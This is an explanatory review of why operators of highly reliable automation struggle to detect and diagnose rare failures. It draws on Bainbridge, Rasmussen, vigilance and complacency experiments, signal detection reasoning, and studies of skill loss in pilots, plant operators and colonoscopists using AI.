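# Rare failures of reliable automation: why operators struggle to diagnose them, and what remote supervision of many processes adds

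## The problem: reliable machines and inexperienced supervisors

Automation has turned many jobs in industry and transport from running a process into supervising one. The operator of an automated plant, pipeline or fleet of vehicles watches a control system do the work and has to step in when it fails. Where failures are rare, the operator gets little practice at this. *Foresight on new and emerging occupational safety and health risks* (Stacey, Ellwood and colleagues, 2018), a report that the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) commissioned, describes a Europe in which technology is very reliable and work is generally safer. When something does go wrong there, people can take some time to realise it, and they then have little or no experience to help them decide what to do. A few workers supervise many of the processes remotely, through data and displays, and may have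 little to do most of the time, which can make matters worse.

The passage on rare failures describes a hypothetical future that nobody had measured, and it cites no accident or experiment. It comes from "Transformation", one of four scenarios of working life in 2025. The project team created them by varying two factors: the pace of economic growth and new technology, and the quality of government together with the public's attitude to that technology. In "Transformation" both turn out well, and average life expectancy is 100. Stacey and colleagues warn readers not to treat the scenarios as forecasts, and only 3 of 25 workshop participants thought this one the most likely.

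The problem appears in the best-run of the four futures. In "Fragmentation", companies spend little on maintenance and equipment fails often, so operators would presumably get plenty of practice. The workshop notes for "Transformation" say that investment would make failures of networked devices rare, so people would be less prepared for them, and that a failure would be very serious when it came. The report also raises concerns that overseeing several processes in different places will overload people and that watching equipment which hardly ever fails will bore them. One job can do both, since months with little to do can be followed by an hour with far too much.

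### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation wears away the abilities operators need for the work it leaves them. She wrote mainly about the process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Two duties usually remain: checking that the automatic system is working properly, and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it is not.

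Controlling a process by hand is a physical skill that fades without use. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. A skilled operator who has spent years monitoring may now control the plant like a beginner. That person will also find it hard to tell whether a swinging reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at that moment.

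To find the fault, operators must know how the process behaves. They recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and in Bainbridge's view they acquire it only by acting on the process and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises leaves them with facts they half understand and soon forget. The operators who monitored the automated plants of her day had often run plants by hand. She reported a concern that the new systems depended on those manual skills, which later generations of operators would not have.

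An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the state of the process. In that time they predicted what it would do and decided how to handle it, and these predictions and decisions are more useful than raw readings. An operator who has taken no part in control lacks this knowledge when the alarm sounds, and has to act on very little information if the fault leaves only a minute or two.

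Close watching cannot make up for this. Citing laboratory work on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the process, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm stops working. Requiring the operator to keep a written log is a weak safeguard, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A long run of good service makes the problem worse by encouraging complacency, in which the operator checks the system less often than its risk warrants.

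It is also odd to ask a person to check a computer that took over the job because it does it better. The computer weighs too many variables too quickly for anyone to follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear how far the operator's assessment can be trusted.

Automatic control can mask a fault as it grows. For example, if a tank has a slow leak, a controller that holds the level constant will open the inlet valve further as the leak widens, and the level reading won't change. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can no longer compensate and the level falls. An operator who has been watching the level has seen nothing wrong for hours and now has an emergency. Bainbridge wanted the automatic system to monitor for unusual movements, such as the valve's gradual opening, and she wanted designers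 to build systems that fail obviously. Gradual loss of performance makes a failure harder to spot, although engineers often count it as a virtue in people.

Bainbridge proposed several remedies, most of them partial. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight can't simply shut down, but its crew may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they need no thought. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But no one can simulate a fault that no one has thought of, and written procedures cannot cover every possibility. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. Where alarms are frequent, operators at least learn through their ordinary work.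 She therefore called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Budget pressures tend to work against that conclusion, because training looks least urgent where failures are rarest. Some economists have begun to model this tradeoff. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a model by Singh and colleagues in which a firm gives up some current output to keep its workers engaged, because engagement builds the skill they will need when an AI system fails.

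*Ironies of Automation* is five pages long, and much of it is reasoning. It doesn't estimate how fast skill fades or how much longer an out-of-practice operator takes to find a fault, though later researchers have measured some of this. The argument also doesn't show that plants would be safer with less automation, because a process that fails a hundredth as often may well do less harm in total, even if its operators handle each failure worse.

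### Detection, diagnosis and recovery

The weaknesses that Bainbridge listed cause harm at different stages of a failure. William Rouse's *Models of human problem solving* (1983), published in the same issue of *Automatica*, splits the response to a system failure into detection, diagnosis and compensation. Detection means noticing that something is abnormal, and diagnosis means working out what has failed and why. Compensation, or "recovery" in plainer terms, means bringing the process back to a safe or normal state. The stages can overlap or happen in a different order, as when a crew shuts a plant down before anyone knows what broke.

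Recognition lag is the time from the start of a fault until the operators understand that there is one. It can be much longer than the time to the first alarm. If an operator sees an odd reading within a minute but blames a bad sensor and believes for the next three hours that the process is sound, the recognition lag is about three hours.

The lag therefore has two possible sources, which need different remedies. Operators may notice a problem late because their attention wanders or the control system masks the signs, and a better alarm can help with that. Operators who know little about the process may also settle more easily on an innocent explanation for what the alarm shows. Another alarm may not help them, because they may explain it away too. Weakened manual skills mostly cause harm later, during recovery.

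### Lost skill and missing experience

Bainbridge's remark about later generations suggests a distinction between deskilling and missing experience, which writers on automation often blur. Deskilling happens when workers lose a skill because automation now does the task. Workers are missing experience when they have never met a given kind of fault or have never done the task by hand. Stacey and colleagues use "de-skilling" for the fading of unused skills and link it to a growing shortage of people who know from experience how to deal with problems. They also use the word for the simplification of jobs, as when a scanner indicates what size box an Amazon worker should use.

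The difference affects what training an employer should provide. Someone who once ran the plant by hand may need only regular refresher sessions, while a newcomer needs the initial training, which routine work at the plant may no longer provide. Even a highly skilled operator with thirty years at the controls may have no experience of the particular fault that occurs today.

Both can be self-reinforcing. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which people lose the ability to take over, cope badly when the automation fails, and then depend on it even more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which is about AI agents (software that carries out tasks for its user), discusses both users whose existing skills decay and users who may never develop basic skills. A firm that automated its work a generation ago will probably have more workers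 who never developed the skills than workers who lost them, because those who once had the skills retire.

### Following a rule and reasoning from knowledge

Practice with one fault helps with another only if the two have something in common, and how much it helps depends on the kind of thinking the new fault requires. Jens Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, gave the standard account of this in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). He had earlier designed a control room for a Danish nuclear reactor and studied how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026).

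Rasmussen distinguished three levels of performance. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, is smooth and practised and needs no conscious attention. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from past success, a colleague's advice or a written procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no stored rule fits. The person has to state the goal explicitly, think of possible plans, and test them, either by trying them or by working through a mental model of how the system works. The levels interact, and a skilled operator moves between them during ordinary work.

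People use the same instrument reading differently at each of the upper two levels. Someone following rules treats it as what Rasmussen called a sign, which indicates which rule to apply. Someone reasoning about the plant treats it as a symbol, which stands for a physical quantity in a model of causes and effects. A sign is enough for choosing a procedure, but it doesn't help predict how the plant will respond to a disturbance it has never had before. Rasmussen thought people found it hard to switch from one way of reading to the other.

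Rasmussen's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. An operator named Frederick told Congress that he had seen a high level in the pressuriser, the vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, and concluded that the system held too much water. He was interpreting the gauge through the emergency procedure, which covered the accidents that the designers had anticipated. The reactor was actually losing water through a relief valve that had stuck open. Another operator, Faust, said that the crew had been considering several procedures and trying to settle on the proper one. "It has not been written, in fact," he added. Rasmussen took this to show how hard it is for people to stop looking for a rule that does not exist. The two accounts fit his distinction closely, but they call for some caution because the men were explaining themselves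 after the event.

An unfamiliar emergency is one for which neither training nor written procedures have prepared the operator, who must quickly use knowledge-based reasoning. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time but are less effective under time pressure. Operators also need a sound model of the process, and according to Bainbridge, years of monitoring do little to build or maintain one.

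### How often an operator meets a fault

An operator who supervises many processes remotely sees more failures than one who watches a single process. Suppose each process fails once in every 20,000 hours of running, and an operator works 1,800 hours a year. An operator watching one process would see 1,800 ÷ 20,000 = 0.09 failures a year, or about one every 11 years. An operator watching twenty at once would see about 1.8 a year. Judged by this number alone, remote supervision seems to solve the problem of inexperience.

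If the process can fail in fifty equally likely ways, the operator with twenty processes meets any given kind of fault 1.8 ÷ 50 = 0.036 times a year, or about once every 28 years.

| Processes watched | Failures met per year | Average wait for any failure | Average wait for one given kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 11 years | 556 years |
| 20 | 1.8 | 7 months | 28 years |
| 100 | 9 | 6 weeks | 5.6 years |

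If failures occur independently, an operator supervising twenty processes for ten years will see about 18 of them, covering roughly 15 of the fifty kinds. The chance that the next failure will be of a kind the operator has never handled is still about 70 per cent. Real faults are not equally likely, so the operator will get most of their practice on a few common kinds, and the uncommon ones will be rarer than the table suggests. Failures may also not be independent, since a common cause (one event that makes many processes need help at the same time) could produce as many in an afternoon as the operator would otherwise see in ten years.

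An operator who supervises many processes has less time to learn each one. The 1,800 hours a year once spent on a single process become 90 hours for each of twenty. At fifteen minutes per process, forming the kind of picture that Bainbridge described would take five hours of a shift, and the first pictures would be out of date before the operator had formed the last. The operator probably gets better at tasks common to all faults, such as reading alarms, calling for help and starting a standard shutdown, which are mostly rule-based in Rasmussen's terms. But the operator knows less about the process that has failed, and needs that knowledge in an unfamiliar emergency.

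Operators can learn from failures their colleagues have handled. Ten operators with twenty processes each will together meet 18 failures a year, and any given kind about once in 2.8 years, so if they record and discuss these failures, they can know far more as a group than any one of them does. Stacey and colleagues doubt that this will happen by itself, because operators who are dispersed and often change jobs have fewer chances to pass on such knowledge informally. One simulator session on each of the fifty kinds every two years would mean 25 sessions a year and give an operator about fourteen times as much exposure to each kind as the job does, but trainers can only include faults they have thought of.

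## Laboratory tests of watching for a failure that rarely comes

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on close watching comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why British airborne radar operators in the Second World War missed more submarines late in a patrol. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had servicemen spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step a second. They had to press a key whenever it moved two steps at once, which happened 12 times each half hour, or once in every 150 movements. They missed about 16 per cent of these double steps in the first half hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each later one.

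Most of the decline came early, and then performance levelled off. After two hours the participants still caught nearly three-quarters of the double steps, so the limit is less absolute than Bainbridge's wording suggests. Instruments do most of the detecting in a control room, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies volume, warns that operators face the same difficulty when the instruments malfunction.

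### Watching while doing other work

Mackworth's participants only had to watch the dial, but most operators have other duties. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it caught) stayed at either about 88 or about 56 per cent for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

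After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than participants whose routine kept changing in reliability. Rarity alone can't explain this, because the constant condition included people whose routine missed nearly half the malfunctions, and they saw more failures than anyone else. People may form a view of how good the automation is and check it less once they see no reason to revise that view. When participants had no other task, they detected failures very efficiently at every level of reliability. So they were able to do the monitoring, but gave it too little attention when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

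Even the better routine missed two of the 16 malfunctions in each ten minutes, or one every five minutes, which is too often to count as rare. Molloy and Parasuraman tested a rarer failure in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Their automation failed only once in a half-hour session, in either the first ten minutes or the last ten. Participants were more likely to miss the failure when it came late, and also when they had several tasks to do.

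Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, raised the automation's reliability to levels they considered realistic. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. High reliability severely impaired monitoring. Performance also fell as participants gained experience with the system, and much of what they learned was that the automation worked. They did worse on displays that took more thought to read.

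As automation became more reliable, participants trusted it more and monitored it less well. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation on two studies of the same design, found that participants who reported more trust and confidence in automation were poorer monitors overall. This doesn't establish that trust caused the misses, since a long period of reliable operation could produce both the trust and the inattention.

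Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and gave attention a central role. They linked complacency with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice without checking it properly. If attention is limited, some complacency is sensible. A pilot who spends time on gauges that are nearly always right has less time for flying. Even someone who divides attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the failure comes, so a miss is weak evidence that the operator was careless.

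Some remedies interrupt long periods of reliable automation. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that temporarily returning an automated task to people improved their monitoring of the automation. Bainbridge had earlier proposed, similarly, a short period of manual control in each shift. Letting people experience a failure also helps. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had participants supervise a process with an aid that identified faults, and varied how long the aid worked before it failed. One failure changed participants' trust and checking more than correct advice did. Operators are therefore likely to be most complacent just before they first experience a failure.

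### The low-prevalence effect

People also miss rare things when searching is their only task. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

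Signal detection theory offers an explanation by separating two things that determine how often a person misses a signal. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell a signal from background noise, and response bias is how much evidence the person requires before reporting one. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe the theory as one of the most successful quantitative theories of human performance. Two operators with equal sensitivity can have very different miss rates if one requires more evidence than the other before calling a reading abnormal.

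The best amount of evidence to require depends on how common faults are. Suppose an operator sees a slightly odd pressure reading. Let p be the probability of a fault before the operator looks, and let L be the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable such a reading is with a fault than without one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fault after the reading are L × p/(1 − p). Reporting a fault has the lower expected cost when these odds are greater than the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Rearranging gives the best threshold:

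Report a fault if L > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

With a threshold of 1, the operator reports a fault whenever the reading is more probable under a fault than under normal operation. This is the best threshold if faults and normal readings are equally common and misses and false alarms are equally bad. At p = 0.001, the first term is 0.999/0.001 = 999. If the two errors are still equally bad, the operator should report a fault only when the reading is at least 999 times as probable under a fault as under normal operation. A miss would have to be 999 times as bad as a false alarm for the best threshold to return to 1.

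The effect on misses is very large. An operator who would catch 84 per cent of faults at a neutral threshold, and raise a false alarm on 16 per cent of normal readings, has a sensitivity of 2 in the theory's standard model, which uses two overlapping bell curves. The table shows how this operator would do on 100,000 readings, 100 of them from faults, at the best threshold for each of three different costs.

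| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best threshold | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | about 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 44 | about 1,570 |
| 999 | 1 | 84 | about 15,850 |

The operator in the first row misses 99 faults in a hundred, yet decides as well as possible given the consequences assumed for each kind of error. Reasonable expectations can therefore lead an operator to miss as many faults as laziness would. In a chemical plant or an aircraft, a miss may well be far more than 999 times as bad as a second look at a gauge, so the best threshold there could be neutral or even lower. But at a neutral threshold this operator raises about 189 false alarms for every fault caught. If managers criticise each needless shutdown, the consequences for the operator personally may be much closer to those in the first row. An operator who has never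 met a fault may also underestimate p considerably, and so require still more evidence.

The formula describes how a perfectly rational observer would behave, but people may miss rare targets for other reasons too. Searchers who seldom find anything also stop looking sooner. Still, Wolfe and colleagues found in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) that rarity mainly changed searchers' threshold and left their sensitivity much the same. Several attempts to persuade people to adopt a better threshold failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the improvement lasted into periods when targets were rare again.

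Airport security services similarly add fake weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. If this raises the share of bags with a target from one in a thousand to one in fifty, the first term of the formula drops from 999 to 49. An employer could do the same with simulated faults on an operator's display. The operator would then need a way to tell simulated faults from real ones before acting on the plant, and it would be dangerous to get used to assuming that alarms are drills.

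### Noticing a gradual decline

Unlike a luggage screener, who judges one picture at a time, an operator watches the same process for hours and can collect evidence. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how much evidence people need to detect that an aid has become less reliable. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. In training they learned the aid's reliability, which was either 75 or 90 per cent. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points without warning, and participants pressed a button once they judged that it had fallen.

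Participants were slow to detect the change. According to the curves that Tan and colleagues fitted to the data, a typical participant had only about a 14 per cent chance of having reported even the ten-point drop after 20 trials, rising to over 90 per cent after 100. A single error is weak evidence that reliability has dropped, because an aid that is right nine times in ten also makes errors when nothing has changed. Part of the recognition lag is therefore unavoidable for anyone who can judge an automated system only by its mistakes.

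The aid's starting reliability also mattered. After 100 trials, participants had an even chance of reporting a decline when reliability had dropped 4.6 points from 90 per cent, or 2.5 points from 75 per cent. Tan and colleagues suggest that people who expect a good aid dismiss its early errors as chance. But participants with the better aid also raised fewer false alarms. When reliability had not changed, a typical participant wrongly reported a decline about 31 per cent of the time with the poorer aid and about 9 per cent with the better one. When reliability had dropped five points, the chance of a correct report was about 68 per cent with the poorer aid and 55 per cent with the better one. Participants with the better aid were therefore more cautious, but they also distinguished a real decline from no change more accurately, perhaps because a rise from 10 errors in a hundred to 15 is more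 noticeable than a rise from 25 to 30.

Reliability fell in eight of each participant's 12 scenarios, and all participants knew that their task included watching for a decline. An operator who isn't expecting a decline would probably take longer to notice it.

### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris studied what happens after an operator notices a failure. Participants made navigation decisions for a car with a simulated expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They worked at one of five levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. When the expert system failed, those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had taken in the basic information about as well as the others but understood less of what it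 meant. Participants at the intermediate levels had less trouble. Being out of the loop thus seems to harm diagnosis even when people have been looking at the right data.

The degree of automation is how much of a task the automation performs, from only displaying information to choosing an action and carrying it out. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees. Each experiment measured performance while the automation worked, and also measured either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is currently going on. With more automation, people did better in routine operation and had a lower workload, but they understood the situation less well and handled failures worse. Wickens and his co-authors call this trade-off the lumberjack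 effect, because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The losses seemed most likely to appear once automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

These experiments included few professional operators in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures either by hand or with a computerised procedure system set to one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected changes in workload and failure handling did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning already doubted the model by 2018, when they gave a talk titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: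 Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Human Factors* with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their most important objection is that a valve failed to close in the simulator while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, when it stops or gives wrong advice. Both sides could accept that a working aid for managing faults could easily improve a crew's response to a stuck valve.

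They also questioned how Jamieson and Skraaning had measured situation awareness. The crews had to show that they knew which plant parameters were important at a given moment. Someone can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and a crew needs the second kind of knowledge when a fault develops. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight.

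The remaining objections were that the study didn't measure routine performance and that, with eight crews in each condition, it might have been too small to detect a difference in how crews handled failures. The objection about size is fair for the results that showed no effect, but not for the rise in situation awareness, which the study did detect. The case against that finding depends on whether the study measured situation awareness well. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion.

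The meta-analysis supports a trade-off when automation fails, mostly among people with little experience of the task. The simulator study gives some reason to think that trained crews can use a highly automated aid without losing their understanding of the plant, as long as the aid works. It is probably the better guide to an event such as a burst pipe while the control system runs as designed. The meta-analysis is closer to a failure of the control system itself, but whether its results hold for professionals remains open. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for more research of the kind Jamieson and Skraaning did.

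### Students and professionals

In most of these experiments, people with a few hours' practice did a simplified task for about half an hour. Professionals have years of training, colleagues beside them, automatic alarms, and a great deal to lose, all of which should help them notice a failure. But they also work shifts of eight or twelve hours and have seen the automation succeed thousands of times. Bailey and Scerbo found that experience with a reliable system made monitoring worse.

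The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied whether novices can stand in for licensed operators, who are hard to recruit. *Novices as models of expert operators*, which describes evidence from the NRC's Human Performance Test Facility, concludes that students can help to identify safety concerns related to workload. This finding is useful, but it does not extend to complacency. Workload depends largely on the demands of the task at that moment, whereas complacency builds up over a long history with one system, which students do not have. The NRC therefore also collects data from licensed operators, in controlled experiments and in their training scenarios.

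The type of work matters too. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* points out that research on automation has concentrated on perception and physical control, often in emergencies, and asks how much of it applies to offices. The reasoning behind the threshold formula should apply, since it depends only on probabilities and costs, but findings about divided attention in a flight simulator may apply less well to someone who can stop and reread a document.

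No laboratory can reproduce the real rate of failure. An operator watching one reliable process may wait more than a decade for a failure, while participants with the better routine in the 1993 experiment waited about five minutes. Researchers can approximate rarity by letting the automation fail only once per participant, but then each person provides only one observation, because someone who has just experienced a failure will expect another. If 40 people take part and half of them notice the failure, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. A study of that size could easily fail to detect the effect of a change in training or display design that raised detection from 50 to 60 per cent, and studies with licensed crews would usually have far fewer participants.

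## Skill loss measured in pilots, plant operators and doctors

After noticing a failure, operators need skills they may not have used in years. Researchers have tested how well working airline pilots and doctors who examine the bowel retain such skills. The evidence on plant operation comes mostly from engineering students who learned to start up a simulated plant and were tested two weeks later.

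### Airline pilots

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. Airline pilots seldom stop flying for four months, so the concern is that they forget while the automation flies. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each.

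The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. All 16 had learned to fly without an autopilot or a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), but only two still practised this even sometimes. Flying an arrival this way, they went off course on 1 of 48 legs and missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. They had more trouble with partial automation when they broke off a landing and climbed away. Steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 with both off. Casner and colleagues saw the same pattern, though weaker, on the arrival, and suspected that the cause was the automatic throttle or the pilots' understanding of it.

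The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and follows the planned route. None of them ever practised this. Nearly all could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no serious error. The others had typically stopped checking the chart to see where they were and what came next.

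The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The pilot in the other seat was working with the researchers and gave no advice.

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
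| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

The pilots detected almost every failure but diagnosed them less reliably, and even a correct diagnosis often came too late to prevent trouble. In the airspeed failure, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning but only five added thrust, and half set off the warning at least four times. In a real crew, they would have had a second pilot's help. But pilots in a simulator probably expect something to go wrong, so they may notice it sooner than on an ordinary flight.

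About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their thinking skills if they let their thoughts drift instead of following what the automation does. The data are consistent with this but can't establish it, because less able pilots may also be less attentive. With 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8.

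A more basic limitation is that the researchers tested each pilot only once. They had no earlier scores for comparison, so they relied on the pilots' reports of thorough early training to infer that skills had faded. The 1971 study did compare the same people over time and found the same difference between hand skills and thinking skills. This makes the inference more credible.

Pilots can also lose their hand-flying skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites Haslbeck and Hoermann's test of 126 airline pilots, in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did. In 2013, the United States Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

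### Starting up a plant

Plant operators rarely carry out some procedures even when nothing fails. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) give the example of shutting down a processing plant, and also list rare emergency tasks such as finding a fault in a nuclear plant. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, studied how people forget a start-up procedure and which kind of refresher training best prevents it.

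In three experiments, each with 80 participants, engineering students trained for two hours on a simulated plant that separates waste water into fresh water and gas. In the first experiment, they learned 13 start-up steps in a fixed order, such as opening a valve to a given flow once a tank had reached a given level. In the second, the final steps depended on which of two temperature conditions occurred, and in the third, students had to run a second short sequence in parallel. A week later, three of the four groups in each experiment had a refresher of about half an hour. One group practised the start-up four times with the manual available. Another did it once without help, as a test, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The third did written exercises, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a sequence. After another week, all four groups had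 to start the plant without help.

The table shows the average share of possible mistakes that each group made in this final test. At the end of the initial training, the groups had averaged between 11 and 27 per cent.

| Procedure | No refresher | Written exercises | One test run | Four practice runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 53% | 42% | 39% | 26% |
| Steps depend on conditions | 67% | 60% | 60% | 35% |
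| Two sequences in parallel | 64% | 43% | 48% | 35% |

Students who went two weeks without practising the newly learned procedure produced about 25 per cent of their earlier gas output with the fixed order, 5 per cent when the steps depended on conditions, and 9 per cent with two sequences. Those who had a refresher produced 63, 28 and 68 per cent respectively.

These figures probably overstate the forgetting, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four attempts at the start with only the first attempt in the final test. Even a student who had forgotten nothing would tend to look worse on that comparison. This bias affects all the groups alike, so it doesn't explain why practice helped.

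The practice group made the fewest mistakes on average in every experiment, but its advantage over the group given a single test run was statistically clear only in the second. Research on verbal learning had suggested that a test might preserve knowledge better than further study, but Frank and Kluge found no such benefit. The sessions were equally long, but the practice group did four start-ups and the test group did one, which may explain why the practice group did better. If an employer has half an hour for training, repeating the real task still looks like the best use of it. The written exercises are a weak substitute when the right step depends on the state of the plant.

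### Doctors looking for growths in the bowel

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and can remove adenomas, growths that may later become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

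Four Polish centres introduced the AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial, and after that the date of an examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared 795 examinations from roughly the three months before the introduction with 648 software-off examinations from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software. The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

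Other things changed during those months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of all patients. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera. The detection rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could mean that their earlier results were partly luck. Budzyń and colleagues list all of these problems. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also cautioned against concluding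 that AI alone had caused the decline.

The results with the software switched on add to the doubt, because doctors then found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, no better than they had done unaided before the software arrived. Randomised trials had found that such software raises the rate by about 8 points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have overestimated the benefit, because exposure to AI had already weakened the doctors in the comparison groups. But that wouldn't explain why the aided rate was no higher than the old unaided one. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both the aided and unaided rates, and so could doctors searching less carefully whether or not the software was on.

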